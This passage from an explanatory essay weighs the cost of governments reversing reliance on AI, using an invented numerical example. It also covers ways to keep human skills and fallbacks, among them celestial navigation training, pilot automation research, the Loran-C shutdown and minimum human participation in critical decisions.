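| 4 | 40% | 4.0 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 70% | 7.0 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 100% | 10.0 | 11.4 | 1.8 |

The government never goes back because doing so always costs more than the damage it expects to prevent. This happens without any official making a mistake or taking a bribe. By the time the government is certain of the harm, it would have to pay $11.4 billion to avoid $10 billion of damage.

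Now suppose the government spends $50 million a year to keep some staff trained, and the cost of going back rises by only 10% a year. Returning the work to people becomes worthwhile in year 3, and the government avoids $10 billion of damage for about $1.5 billion, including the training. Since the harm has only a 5% chance of being real, the ability to go back is worth about $430 million at the start, enough to pay for more than eight years of training. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that all the damage comes after year 6, but the result holds whenever the cost of going back stays higher than the damage that the evidence so far gives reason to expect.

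### Keeping a way back

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack GPS. The Navy could revive the skill because textbooks and some experienced navigators remained. Practice also has to cover the skills most likely to fade. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that, after years of relying on automation, they could still handle the controls well. They had more trouble with tasks that also require thought, such as keeping track of their position and noticing failed instruments. A doctor or programmer who only approves an AI system's work may likewise lose judgment while keeping routine skills.

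Patients may get worse examinations on days when clinicians practice without AI. Having clinicians train on recorded cases would avoid some of that harm. A more drastic policy, based on a model by Acemoglu and his colleagues, would be a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Deliberately making medical advice less accurate would be hard to defend, especially based on a theoretical model.

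Fallback systems are easy to cut because they seem useless until the main system fails. In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, a network of radio beacons that ships could use if GPS failed, to save about $190 million over five years. GPS jamming has since become common near war zones. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the expertise and records. A hospital or tax office could check by working without AI for a day, and then for a week, since some problems appear only once a backlog builds up. As with spare computing capacity, regulators would probably have to require such tests of every business in a critical industry.

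Using several suppliers protects a customer if one of them fails, raises its prices or loses its license. A downloaded model offers similar protection, because the developer can't withdraw it. Neither makes the customer less dependent on AI itself, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Limits are easiest to impose before anyone depends on the technology. In 1991 governments agreed to ban mining in Antarctica, where no one had mines or mining jobs to defend. But that early stage is also when governments know least about what to limit, a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time a technology's effects are known, it is hard to change. A ban on all AI in government, for example, would give up large benefits to prevent harms that may never occur.

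A narrower rule would require people to keep making certain decisions. Moon and Boudreaux suggest considering minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Such a rule would do little if people approved whatever AI proposed, so they would also need time, independent information and enough practice to disagree. Governments could start with work where failure would be disastrous and training takes many years, such as running a power grid or commanding nuclear forces. They could let AI take over tasks that people could relearn in a few weeks.
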